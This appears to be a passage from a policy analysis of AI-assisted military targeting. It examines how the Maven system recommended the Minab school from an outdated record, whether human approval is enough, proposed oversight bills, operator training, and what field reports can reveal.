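On the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. There is strong evidence that they were American. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to two US cruise missiles. In March, Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) described an early Pentagon finding that a US missile had hit the school because of a "targeting error". The US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility by September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

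The death toll is uncertain. The UN mission counted 157 people killed, including 123 children, while Turse reported at least 175. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, though no court has ruled on this.

The main account of how the school became a target is a Bloomberg investigation, summarised by EconoTimes. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Maven then included it among that day's recommended targets, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, also thinks the basic problem was that nobody had adequately updated the record after the site changed.

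Other failures had little to do with AI. Just Security cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. If so, better software might not have helped, because people already had a reason to check. Bloomberg also reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, partly because of staff cuts. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm. That programme called for mapping where civilians were before an attack.

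David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but this doesn't settle whether Maven's recommendation made a difference. An analyst working without Maven might have picked the school from the same outdated record. But with hours instead of minutes, the analyst might have looked at a recent photograph and seen a playground. The published accounts don't establish whether Claude had any part in recommending this site, whether Maven showed staff how old the record was, or how long anyone spent reviewing it.

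The Pentagon may know some of the answers. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. It had not published the results by 23 October, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections.

### Whether human approval is enough

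The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutes. None represented the Pentagon, so the commission didn't test the military's account directly.

In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses argued human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. AI is doing more of the work of identifying and recommending targets, which leaves people less time to intervene. The critics' concern therefore covers decision support as well as weapons that choose their own targets. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that militaries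 are bringing AI into decisions about how much force to use and how to weigh expected harm to civilians.

The Patriot case supports the critics on one point, because a person with only a minute and the software's label can't do much checking. But faster software doesn't have to mean less review. If it cuts the preparation of a target from three hours to ten minutes, a commander can spend the time saved on checking that target or on attacking more targets. Lee (2026) reports in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defended AI before the Senate by pointing to its advantages in areas such as "targeting cycles". Neither side has shown how commanders in Epic Fury divided the time they saved.

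Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill from July that would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This might not have saved the school in Minab, because the outdated military record was presumably a non-AI source, and checking Maven's recommendation against it would have wrongly confirmed the target. A requirement for recent evidence from a separate source would be more useful. The bill also exempts missile defence, where people often have too little time for such a check, but where both Patriot shootings took place.

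The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Software could plausibly catch outdated records by comparing them with new images of thousands of sites. Staff would need to know how many it misses, or they might trust it as much as some of them trusted Maven.

### What operators and commanders say they need

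Few operators have spoken publicly about what would make them trust these tools in combat. The battle managers in the DASH experiments valued the software's plans as a starting point, but they were working in exercises, not combat. Stanley attributes Maven's progress to engineers who worked alongside its users and built tools around how people make decisions under pressure. This approach probably makes a tool more useful, but it can also make people trust it more without making its recommendations more accurate.

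Tucker reports that the Air Force's plans for AI agents call for new doctrine, training and permissions. Permissions might let an agent draft a plan for moving aircraft but require a person to send it. Doctrine would have to specify who checks the plan and what happens if that person is unavailable. An operator could reasonably trust an agent more under such limits, even if it were no more accurate, because its mistakes would do less harm.

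Training will be a large task. Stanley reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, has more than 1.2 million users and has trained more than 30,000 people, about one for every 40 users. Many users may need little training to draft a memo, but some of the platform's agents already give guidance on the law of armed conflict.

The content of the training also matters. Patriot crews had practised routines until they were good at them, which Hawley argues made them believe they were ready for combat. According to a presentation from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), some Patriot simulators didn't train operators to deal with false targets. The Defense Science Board, quoted by Hawley, recommended training with confusing scenarios that included surprises not covered in the briefing. For Maven, trainers could plant an outdated record in an exercise and see who asks for a recent photograph.

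Stanley also reports a fourfold increase in users, but this is weak evidence of trust, since people may have no other way to get the information they need.

### What field reports can show

Public reports from Epic Fury can show that the military used AI for targeting on a large scale, but not how often the AI was wrong. Officials have a reason to publicise successes, while outsiders mostly learn about failures that kill many people. If an analyst rejected a mistaken recommendation, the public may never hear about it.

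Secrecy keeps information even from the people responsible for oversight. NOTUS found that leaders of House defence committees didn't know how the military was using AI against Iran. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what lawmakers should ask about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew which sites Maven tends to miss could hide weapons there. But the Pentagon could publish how many recommendations people rejected, since that number wouldn't identify any targets.

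The lack of a comparable campaign fought without AI is harder to overcome. Kane and Chaudhry report that the opening tempo was more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but the two campaigns also differed in weapons, aircraft, enemies and aims. Nobody can tell from that comparison how much of the increase came from Maven, or whether Maven made civilians safer.

The military could get better evidence by giving a random sample of proposed targets to a separate team that works without Maven's recommendations. Both teams would need access to recent intelligence, and reviewers would have to judge the results without knowing which team produced them. Even if the reviewers found no mistakes in a sample of 300 targets, there could still be about 130 mistakes among 13,000.

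A field hospital could learn more about triage software, because it can follow its own patients. It could use the software on randomly chosen days and compare survival rates on those days and the others, adjusting for how badly hurt the casualties were. On days without the software, staff might apply what they had learned from it, which would make its effect look smaller than it is.
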